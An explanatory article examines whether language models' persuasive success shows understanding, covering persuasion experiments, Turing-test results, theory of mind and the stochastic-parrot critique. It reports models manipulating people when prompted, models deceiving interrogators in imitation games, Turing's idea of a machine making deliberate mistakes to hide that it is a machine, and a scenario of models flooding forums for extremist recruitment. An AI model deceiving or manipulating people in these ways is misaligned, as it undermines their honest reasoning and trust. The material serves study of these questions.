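# Whether persuasive language models understand, and how their persuasiveness is measured

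## Persuasion, belief and understanding

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and it is well established that current models can persuade people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political topics with 19 models. Their attitudes moved by about 10 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the strongest models are more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations. The dispute is over what such results show about the models.

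There are three main views on whether a model's persuasiveness shows that it understands what it says. The first is that persuasive success is evidence of understanding. The second is that the success is an effect of fluent wording on readers, who supply the meaning themselves. People who hold this view often call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins word sequences by probability without reference to meaning. The third is that persuading and understanding are separate abilities, so a system can have either without the other.

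### Training

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they have the program predict hidden parts of a very large body of text. For a chatbot, the hidden part is normally the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "the capital of France is", the token "Paris" should get a high one. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce −log p(next token | tokens so far), which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Nobody writes grammar or geography into the program by hand. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes the result as a complex statistical model of how words and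 phrases in the training text correlate. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the amount of text for the model Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which shapes how the model responds to people. In one common method, human raters pick the better of two replies to the same request, and a separate program learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, then trains the language model to produce replies that this program scores highly. According to scientists' findings summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in what models can do come increasingly from post-training.

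Persuasive writing can enter at either stage of training. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists several routes. The pre-training text contains a great deal of writing meant to persuade. Developers can also reward a model directly for persuasive replies. And a model may have learned from its training what sort of text tends to follow an instruction like "persuade this person to donate to charity". Jones and Bergen deliberately describe the routes this way to explain the behaviour without assuming that the model intends anything.

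### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is communication that changes someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The persuader is the party trying to bring about the change, and the target is the person they are trying to persuade. A belief is something the target takes to be true, for instance that a tax on sugary drinks reduces obesity. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as support for the tax. A person may believe that the tax works and still oppose it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes communication that shapes or reinforces a view, so a speech that strengthens its audience's existing opinion is persuasive even if nobody changes their position.

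Jones and Bergen distinguish persuasion from coercion on the grounds that persuasion works through the target's own thinking and can in principle be resisted. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence that the target can inspect, and manipulation, which covertly deceives people or bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or a moment of fear. They classify deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs.

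Simon uses the word "persuasion" only for the open kind and contrasts it with manipulation, whereas most experimenters use it for both. The broad use is practical because a person or model told to change someone's mind will usually mix the two, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, a leaflet may contain only true statements and still mislead because its writer left out every fact that favoured the other side. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, which found that a Google model could produce manipulative behaviour when prompted to, and could change both what people believed and what they did. However, the measure of success does not separate open persuasion from manipulation, because participants who changed their beliefs or behaviour may have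 responded to a sound argument, a manipulative one or both.

Words like "lying" and "manipulating" are also difficult to apply to machines, because their ordinary definitions mention what the speaker believes and intends, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or intentions at all. Defining persuasion by its effect avoids this problem. "The model persuaded her" then means that the model's words caused a change in her, whether or not the model meant anything by them. A definition that required beliefs or intentions would prejudge the question that the experiments are supposed to inform.

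### Belief change and perceived persuasiveness

Belief change is how much a message or conversation shifts people's stated beliefs or attitudes, compared with a control group. Suppose people rate their support for a policy at 40 out of 100, talk with a chatbot, and then rate it at 52. If a control group that chatted about something unrelated went from 40 to 43, the belief change is 9 points, not 12.

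Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people judge a text to be, whether or not it changes what they believe. For example, readers might give an elegant essay in favour of closing a town centre to cars 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness. Their average support for the closure might still be 35 out of 100, the same as before they read it, because those who drive to work admire the argument but still need to park. A clumsy note can also change readers' minds despite a low rating, if it contains a fact they did not know.

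Ratings of persuasiveness and changes in opinion diverged in one small experiment. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7 and restated their opinion. In one of the first two conversations and one of the last two, the chatbot received readings of the participant's heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told participants only before the third conversation that the chatbot could read these signals. Persuasiveness ratings were lower in the last two conversations, but movement towards the chatbot's position showed no such drop. Because the sample was small and the announcement always came at the midpoint, it is unclear whether the announcement or fatigue lowered the ratings. Both measures were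 higher when the chatbot had access to the readings, however, so they are not unrelated.

Researchers disagree about how well persuasiveness ratings predict real effects. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes the dispute and cites newer evidence in favour of ratings, including a study in which anti-vaping adverts that participants initially rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Even so, a rating is a prediction of belief change and cannot be counted as an actual change in belief.

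### Three senses of understanding

Understanding has no agreed definition, as Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who studies what AI models learn, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of this disagreement is probably about the word "understanding", which people in the debate use in at least three senses.

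In one sense, understanding a subject means performing well on varied tasks that involve it. The tasks must vary because a model may be able to pass a single test by using a shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers noticed that words such as "not" often indicated the right answer. When they altered the test so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than random guessing. Later models are far more capable, but they can still do well on one task and badly on a related one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models, tested on 32 concepts, defined them correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed when they had to use the same concepts to classify, write or edit something.

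In another sense, understanding a word means grasping what it refers to. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is "tickle". People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas a language model has only encountered the word alongside other words. The Harvard Gazette retells a related example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it knows nothing about him. Whether reference requires a body is contested. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses an account by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière on which direct contact with the world is unnecessary. On their account, a system instead needs internal states that stand in the right informational relation to things in the world, and a history of selection that has given those states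 the function of carrying that information.

"Understanding" can also mean having a causal model, an internal picture of what depends on what that lets one work out what would happen if something were different. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who consults an AI model about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. She needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related, or is repeating medical language. The diagnosis might sound equally convincing in either case.

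An experiment with simulated planets shows that a system can have one kind of understanding, the ability to predict accurately, without another, a causal model of what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict where planets would move next. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to give the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A system that had worked out the orbits from this law should learn the new task from a few examples. But the forces the transformer gave were inaccurate, and the formula that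 best fitted them was physically meaningless and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This outcome is not inevitable. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) got a transformer to learn a Newtonian model by restricting its input to the two most recent steps of the orbit. Two successive positions are enough to determine a planet's location and velocity, which Newton's mechanics uses to compute the next step. When given a longer stretch of past positions, the network instead fitted the geometric shape of the orbit, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Good orbit predictions alone would not have shown which model a network had learned.

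### Theory of mind

A causal model of the target is useful to a persuader. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict other people's actions from their beliefs and desires. Psychologists often test it with a story about a false belief. In one such story, a boy named Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The person being tested is asked where Maxi will look when he returns. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he still believes the chocolate is there.

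A correct answer does not prove that a person or program has thought about Maxi's beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule that people look for things where they last saw them would produce the same answer. They call the ability to link cues, such as where someone last saw an object, to behaviour associative theory of mind. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of what people do. Planning theory of mind uses such a causal model, in a live exchange, to work out how to change another person's mind. For example, someone who wants a friend to go vegan might find out whether the friend cares about animals or the climate, or spends a lot of time cooking, and choose an argument to suit.

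Researchers can look for evidence of theory of mind inside a model as well as in its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), explains the steps with Maxi's story. Researchers use a small program called a probe to try to read from the model's internal activity where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, as distinct from where it really is. If the probe succeeds, they alter that activity and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly, which would show that the model was using the information and not merely storing it. Such work is still scarce, partly because it requires access to a model's weights. Most persuasion experiments yield only behavioural evidence, namely the messages the model wrote and the answers people gave before and after reading them.

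## The case that convincing people is evidence of understanding

People usually judge each other's understanding by behaviour. To check whether a pupil understands photosynthesis, a teacher asks questions and listens to the answers. The view that persuasive success is evidence of understanding applies the same standard to machines. In its most defensible form, it holds that a system that understands what it is saying is more likely to convince people than one that does not. Success should therefore raise confidence that the system understands, though it is not proof.

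### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

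In most later versions of Turing's imitation game, known as the Turing test, a machine and a person both try to convince an interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. In 2014 the organisers of one event used this figure as the pass mark and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) regards that pass mark as a misreading of Turing's prediction.

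The game is a persuasion task because the machine wins by convincing the interrogator that it is human. That belief is false, so winning requires deception. Turing thought winning would still take broad ability, because the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In the paper's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum, 105621, is 100 too low. Turing says later in the paper that a machine playing well would make deliberate mistakes, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it is a machine.

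Turing discusses understanding most directly in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that examiners already play a two-person version of the game when they use oral examinations to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it would not scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

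The examiner in this exchange keeps changing the line, and the machine has to work out how each change would affect the metre or the compliment. That seems to require something like a causal model of the poem. A memorised commentary would be unlikely to cover all the examiner's suggestions. Turing also argued that anyone who dismisses such answers as evidence when a machine gives them should, to be consistent, dismiss them when people give them, and would then be sure of no mind but their own.

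### Language models in the game

For decades no program passed a convincing version of the test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe experiments in which current models did. They had announced the first results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid volunteers from Prolific, a research recruitment website. An interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human.

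Some models received only a minimal prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation starts) that told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, which was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. They later ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators picked the program as the human.

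| Program | Prompt | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none | 23% | 17% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the program as the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators judged it to be human more often than the real people it was compared with.

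GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with either prompt, but its success rate doubled when the researchers told it what sort of person to imitate. Much of the result therefore reflects manner, and people worked out which manner would succeed. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) reduced their own influence on ChatGPT 5.2's performance by having it write its own role prompt from the game description that human players received. They added only an instruction to match the length of the other player's answers. They expected the model to fail because the game was in Finnish, which is scarce in training text and differs markedly between everyday speech and writing. In 36 games, judges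 identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided in the other three. The games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions in each.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit and also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, to make the comparison Turing asked for. Interrogators identified the model correctly in 36 of 37 games, but were right in only 16 of 37 when a man imitated a woman. The model clearly failed by Turing's own standard. It is hard to say how much the stricter procedure contributed, because the model was weaker than those that passed elsewhere and was prompted to use formal language.

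Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people who accept that models have passed the Turing test disagree about whether the models therefore show signs of intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of their games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A model that passes has therefore shown that it can reproduce how people chat, including their ignorance, but it may have had little chance to show that it understands chess or poetry.

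### What changing a mind demands

Changing someone's mind about medicine or politics seems to demand more than small talk does. Suppose a man refuses a flu vaccination because he fell ill shortly after the last one. A persuader first has to follow his objection, that the injection made him ill, and then choose a reason that answers it, such as the fact that an injected flu vaccine contains no live virus and so cannot cause flu. Figures on hospital admissions for flu would not answer him. The persuader also has to fit the case to the listener. If the man thinks of himself as healthy but will soon visit a newborn grandchild, the risk to the baby may matter more to him than the risk to himself. He may then raise a new objection, and the persuader would have to repeat the process.

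Each of these steps requires something people ordinarily count as understanding. The persuader needs a causal model of the subject to explain why the vaccine cannot cause flu, and a causal model of the man to predict which consideration will persuade him. Moore and colleagues call using this second model in conversation "planning theory of mind". A system that could do all this on hundreds of topics, with people who object in unexpected ways, would also understand in the sense of performing well on varied tasks. The argument is weaker if understanding means grasping what words refer to, since the steps do not obviously require contact with the things being discussed, such as needles or babies.

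The argument is weakest where it says that persuasion "demands" these steps. A careful persuader would follow them, but the man might also agree because the persuader sounds confident or because he is tired of arguing. In Moore and colleagues' own experiments, a model persuaded people without showing that it could plan around their mental states, which suggests that persuasion can work in other ways. A defender of the view can accept this and still say that those other ways are less reliable, particularly with a listener who keeps objecting.

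### Children's persuasion and the evolution of reasoning

Developmental psychologists already treat persuasion as a sign of what a child understands about other minds. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) summarises several such experiments. In one, children aged 3 to 8 tried to get a hand puppet to eat broccoli or brush its teeth. The puppet refused up to three times, each time giving a belief as its reason. Children who did better on false-belief tests, which check whether a child understands that someone can be mistaken, produced a greater number of different arguments. In another experiment, by Bartsch and London, children aged 4 to 12 chose the argument most likely to persuade a character's mother to buy a pet or a toy. Those who did better on theory-of-mind tests were better at picking an argument that suited the mother's opinions.

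*Nimble negotiators* (2018) reports on 167 children aged 3 to 12, some deaf or autistic, who took theory-of-mind tests and held unscripted persuasive conversations. Older children in all groups made sophisticated, informative arguments more often. Moore and colleagues value persuasion tasks because these test a causal understanding of other minds during a live exchange, whereas a child answering a question about Maxi is only a spectator.

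Barajas and colleagues' own experiment gives more qualified support. They asked 143 children to imagine wanting the last slice of cake at a friend's birthday party and to persuade the friend's mother to give it to them. Arguments about the child's own wants, such as being very hungry, earned fewer points than arguments directed at the mother, such as praise for her baking. Children who were better at working out what other people feel scored higher, but skill at reasoning about what other people believe did not predict scores once the researchers controlled for the first ability. If the same held more widely, persuasive skill would be better evidence of understanding what people feel than of understanding what they believe.

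Children in these experiments earned points for arguments that took account of the listener, so some of the link between persuasion and theory of mind was built into the measure. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that indicators of persuasive ability often measure attention to mental states. In the cake task, an experimenter played the mother and asked for another argument whatever the child said, so the child didn't have to change anyone's mind. The experiments show that children who understand other people tend to take more account of the listener when they argue. They provide much less evidence that such arguments work better, and none about language models, which are trained on more persuasive writing than any child could read.

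The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others make. This would explain why people are so quick to find reasons for what they already think, a habit that is useful for arguing a case but a handicap when seeking the truth alone. It would also explain why groups that debate a logical problem often solve it when most of their members could not do so alone.

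If Mercier and Sperber are right that reasoning is for arguing, a system that argues well is doing the central thing human reasoners do. Their theory also makes listeners part of the test, because people would have evolved to check arguments before accepting them. But other scientists dispute the theory, and it is about how humans came to reason. A machine that produces good arguments may not produce them the same way, just as a chess program need not choose its moves as a grandmaster does.

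### The inference as a likelihood ratio

Probabilities make the argument more exact. Let U mean that a system understands, in whichever of the three senses is at issue, and let S mean that it succeeds in persuading. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(U | S) / P(not U | S) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(S | U) / P(S | not U)]

The left-hand side is the odds that the system understands, given that it has persuaded someone. The first bracket is the odds before the success. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of success for a system that understands divided by the probability for one that does not. If the ratio is above 1, the success is evidence of understanding, though it may be very weak evidence.

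How strongly a success at persuasion supports understanding depends on how often a system without understanding would succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that a system understands, and thinks a system with understanding would persuade people 60% of the time. If a system without understanding would succeed 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A success then moves the odds to 1.2 to 1, which raises the probability of understanding only from 50% to about 55%. If a system without understanding would succeed just 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, and the same success raises the probability to about 92%.

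The starting odds matter too. A sceptic who began at 10% would move to about 57% with a likelihood ratio of 12, but only to about 12% with a ratio of 1.2. Five independent successes with a ratio of 1.2 each would take someone from 50% to about 71%. But if the first success came from a trick that works on most people, the other four probably came from the same trick and add almost nothing. Success across different topics and kinds of listener is stronger evidence.

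The ideal way to estimate the success rate without understanding is to test a system that everyone agrees lacks it, such as ELIZA. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of its five-minute games and GPT-4.5 with a persona in 73% (185 of 254), a difference too large to blame on luck or inattentive judges. A more serious rival explanation is that a system could learn how people talk and argue from an enormous amount of human writing, without understanding any of it. Such a system, if it is possible, would easily outperform ELIZA. Critics and defenders don't agree on any example of one, so they also dispute how often it would succeed. Critics think the rate would be high because they believe people are convinced mostly by fluent wording, while defenders think it would be low, at least for conversations that go beyond familiar material.

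### The objection that judges are easily fooled

If judges are easy to fool, systems without understanding will often succeed and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. There is good evidence that judges attend to the wrong things. Segersven and Henttonen found that Finnish judges who relied on linguistic cues, most often colloquial wording, were wrong more often than right. One judge took a missing comma and an informal word ending as signs of a human. In the American experiments, interrogators also most often cited linguistic style. People who knew about language models or frequently used chatbots were no more accurate than others.

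Jones and Bergen reply that a model cannot pass through superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This is only partly convincing. Comparing the model with a real person does prevent it from passing because a judge calls everyone human. But if judges decide by slang and typing errors, a model can beat a real person on those alone, and the effect of the persona suggests that something like this happened.

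A harder test would support the view better. Slang and a confident tone may be enough to convince a stranger in a few minutes, but a longer conversation with a judge who knows the subject and follows up on weak answers should leave fewer shortcuts. Models without understanding would then succeed less often, which would raise the likelihood ratio.

So far, extra time has made little difference. Among participants from Prolific, LLaMa with a persona won 65% of its games at five minutes and 56% at fifteen, and ELIZA's win rate fell from 27% to 17%. Both declines fit the reply, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Temtsin and colleagues also found no significant effect of game length on accuracy. Participants may simply spend the extra minutes on more small talk.

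Better-informed judges seem to matter more. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which programs imitated a particular person from ten years of private messages. The programs did far better with strangers than with people who knew the person. Wellyanto and colleagues then tried a harder game, in which a model imitated one of them in conversations with friends and colleagues. Judges chose the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the model over a friend doing the same imitation in 7 of 10. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, so the experiment is too small to show whether the model could pass. Segersven and Henttonen recall a test among rock climbers in which a model had the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

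A test can also become better at exposing machines without becoming better at measuring understanding. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. A model exposed this way might still understand a great deal, and a witness who lacked common knowledge often turned out to be the human. Questioning like that in Turing's oral examination is a more useful way to make a test of understanding stricter. A model that had convinced an engineer to build a flood wall, for example, would have to say how its case would change if the reservoir upstream closed, or if the houses behind the wall stood on higher ground. Stock arguments for flood walls would help little with those questions, so an engineer who was still convinced after asking them would be much stronger evidence of understanding than a layperson persuaded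 by the opening pitch.

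## The stochastic-parrot critique

The linguist Emily Bender and several co-authors gave the best-known explanation of how a system without understanding could often convince people. They argue that a language model learns how words combine but not what anyone means by them, and that readers supply the meaning without noticing. On this view, a persuasive message from a model is mostly evidence of its readers' skill at interpreting language.

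The dispute goes back to a long Twitter argument in 2018, recounted in *To Dissect an Octopus*, over whether a learner can get meaning from the form of language alone. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) set out the critique's argument about meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) added the phrase "stochastic parrot" and an explanation of why readers are taken in.

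### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller begin with definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or the bytes of a text file. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language, namely a communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to convey or bring about. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

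The same words can serve many intents, so Bender and Koller add another relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across uses. Suppose someone says that a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon". The listener knows from the conventional meaning only that "Napoleon" refers to the French emperor. To understand the intent, the listener has to guess from the situation that the photographer wanted a hand tucked inside a coat.

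Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system that learns only by predicting text. They argue that such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. Its training data contains only form, not the writers' intents or the things they were writing about, and a learner cannot work out how form relates to these if it never encounters them.

Most of the dispute is about whether text contains too little information for a model to learn meaning from it. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from scratch using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. They also imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never on what any program does with a given input. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, because nothing in its training showed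 what running one involves.

They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by playing briefly with a Mandarin speaker, but not by watching Mandarin television or listening to Mandarin radio. These findings suggest that children need interaction to learn a language, but they are weak evidence about what a very different kind of learner could extract from trillions of words.

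### The octopus test

In Bender and Koller's main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns. In time it can accurately predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

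The octopus manages small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has noticed that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A described similar-sounding projects, so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus fails, because helping her requires connecting the words to real sticks and a real bear.

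To see how an actual model would respond, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 (2019) a version of A's last message. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store.

Bender and Koller draw two conclusions from the octopus story, and the first could be true even if the second is false. The first is that the octopus has not learned meaning, which follows almost directly from their definition of meaning. The second is a prediction that its replies will eventually go wrong. They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But it could instead learn general rules that produce suitable replies to new messages. The islanders' talk about slack ropes and heavy coconuts contains a lot of information about how ropes and coconuts behave, and a good enough pattern-finder might build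 a working model of catapults from it.

Bender and Koller consider a possible counterexample, in which programs learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each. If such programs became as accurate as ones trained on matched translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest that it might show instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply would work for any success, so if it is accepted, no behaviour could count as evidence against the critique. For example, if a model trained on text changed people's minds about vaccines, a critic could decide that this needs no understanding either.

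### The 2021 paper

By 2021, developers had built much larger models, such as GPT-3, which could keep to a topic for several paragraphs. In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", published that year, Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to go together and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random or governed by probability, and the parrot stands for speech without comprehension. They argue that nothing a model writes is based on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

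Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that the apparent coherence of a language model's text is "in the eye of the beholder" and comes from how people read. Someone who gets a letter from a stranger forms a rough idea of who wrote it and what the writer expects them to know, then uses that idea to work out what the writer means. Readers do the same with a model's text because they know no other way to make sense of language.

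This would explain how a model could persuade people without understanding anything, a possibility the 2021 paper warns about. Extremists could have GPT-3 write posts in the voice of a conspiracy theorist and fill message boards with them, so that potential recruits felt surrounded by people who agreed. The posts might change recruits' beliefs even though, on the paper's account, GPT-3 meant nothing by what it wrote.

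### ELIZA

The classic case of readers supplying meaning is ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) explains how it worked. Some rules swapped "I" and "you" and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Others looked for keywords, so that a sentence containing "everybody" could produce "Who in particular are you thinking of?" In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mainly turns patients' statements back into questions, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world.

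Weizenbaum expected people who saw the program's rules to realise that nothing in it understood them. He was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and when some psychologists hoped to use it to make therapy more widely available. The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to attribute thought or understanding to a computer that produces fluent language.

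Anyone can read ELIZA's rules and confirm that they contain no model of the user's troubles. ELIZA is therefore useful evidence that readers can supply nearly all of the meaning, though it leaves open how much they supply when a program answers the particular points they raise. Readers' willingness to find a mind in text also can't explain why GPT-4.5 did so much better than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's games, since the interrogators had that willingness with both programs.

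Bender also uses ELIZA to argue against Turing's test. She writes that in 1950 a machine that could hold an open-ended conversation would have seemed good evidence of thought, but ELIZA showed that the test requires only a simulation of conversation. This is a fair objection to tests that consist of small talk, but it is less convincing against the oral examination Turing described, because ELIZA could not have explained why comparing someone to a winter's day would spoil the compliment in a sonnet.

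### What the phrase claims

People use "stochastic parrot" to make at least three claims about language models. One is that the models only copy or recombine text they have seen. Another is that their words have no connection to the world. A third is that their fluent wording leads readers to see meaning or thought that is not there. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

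Some defenders treat "stochastic parrot" as a metaphor. *In defense of stochastic parrots* argues that it is a useful metaphor for how language models work, and an interview article by Bender, Costello and colleagues discusses how it has affected popular and educational discussion of AI. Although a metaphor can be apt or misleading without being strictly true or false, researchers can test the 2021 paper's outright denial that the models' text rests on any model of the world.

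### Whether models only recombine text

If a network only joined up sequences it had seen, nothing in its internal activity should correspond to the situation the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using a probe, they could read from the network's activity which squares held black discs, held white discs or were empty. When they altered this activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it had been using its internal board to predict moves.

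Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested a case closer to the Java example. They trained a model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave examples of where the robot started and finished, but not where it went in between. A probe could still recover the intermediate positions from the model's activity, so the model had learned something that its training text left out. This result is compatible with Bender and Koller's argument, because they had allowed that examples of inputs and outputs could give a learner some access to what programs mean.

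Researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model, plans ahead by having it complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found internal activity associated with "rabbit", the word that later ended the second line, before the model had written that line's first word. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. A system that chose each word only because it often follows the previous few would not need to represent a later word in advance.

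These experiments contradict the 2021 paper's denial that language models have any model of the world, at least as a general claim about systems trained to predict text. They don't show that a model has a good internal picture of every subject it writes about. An Othello board is a very small world, and the list of moves fully determines its state. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity.

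### Machine-checked proofs

Bender's June 2026 encyclopedia article offers another explanation for apparent reasoning. She suggests that the systems model which words are likely to come next, and that the people testing them interpret the output as reasoning. Proofs checked by computer avoid this problem because they can count as correct without anyone interpreting them. In a proof checker such as Lean, both the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the rules, regardless of how confident or elegant the wording is.

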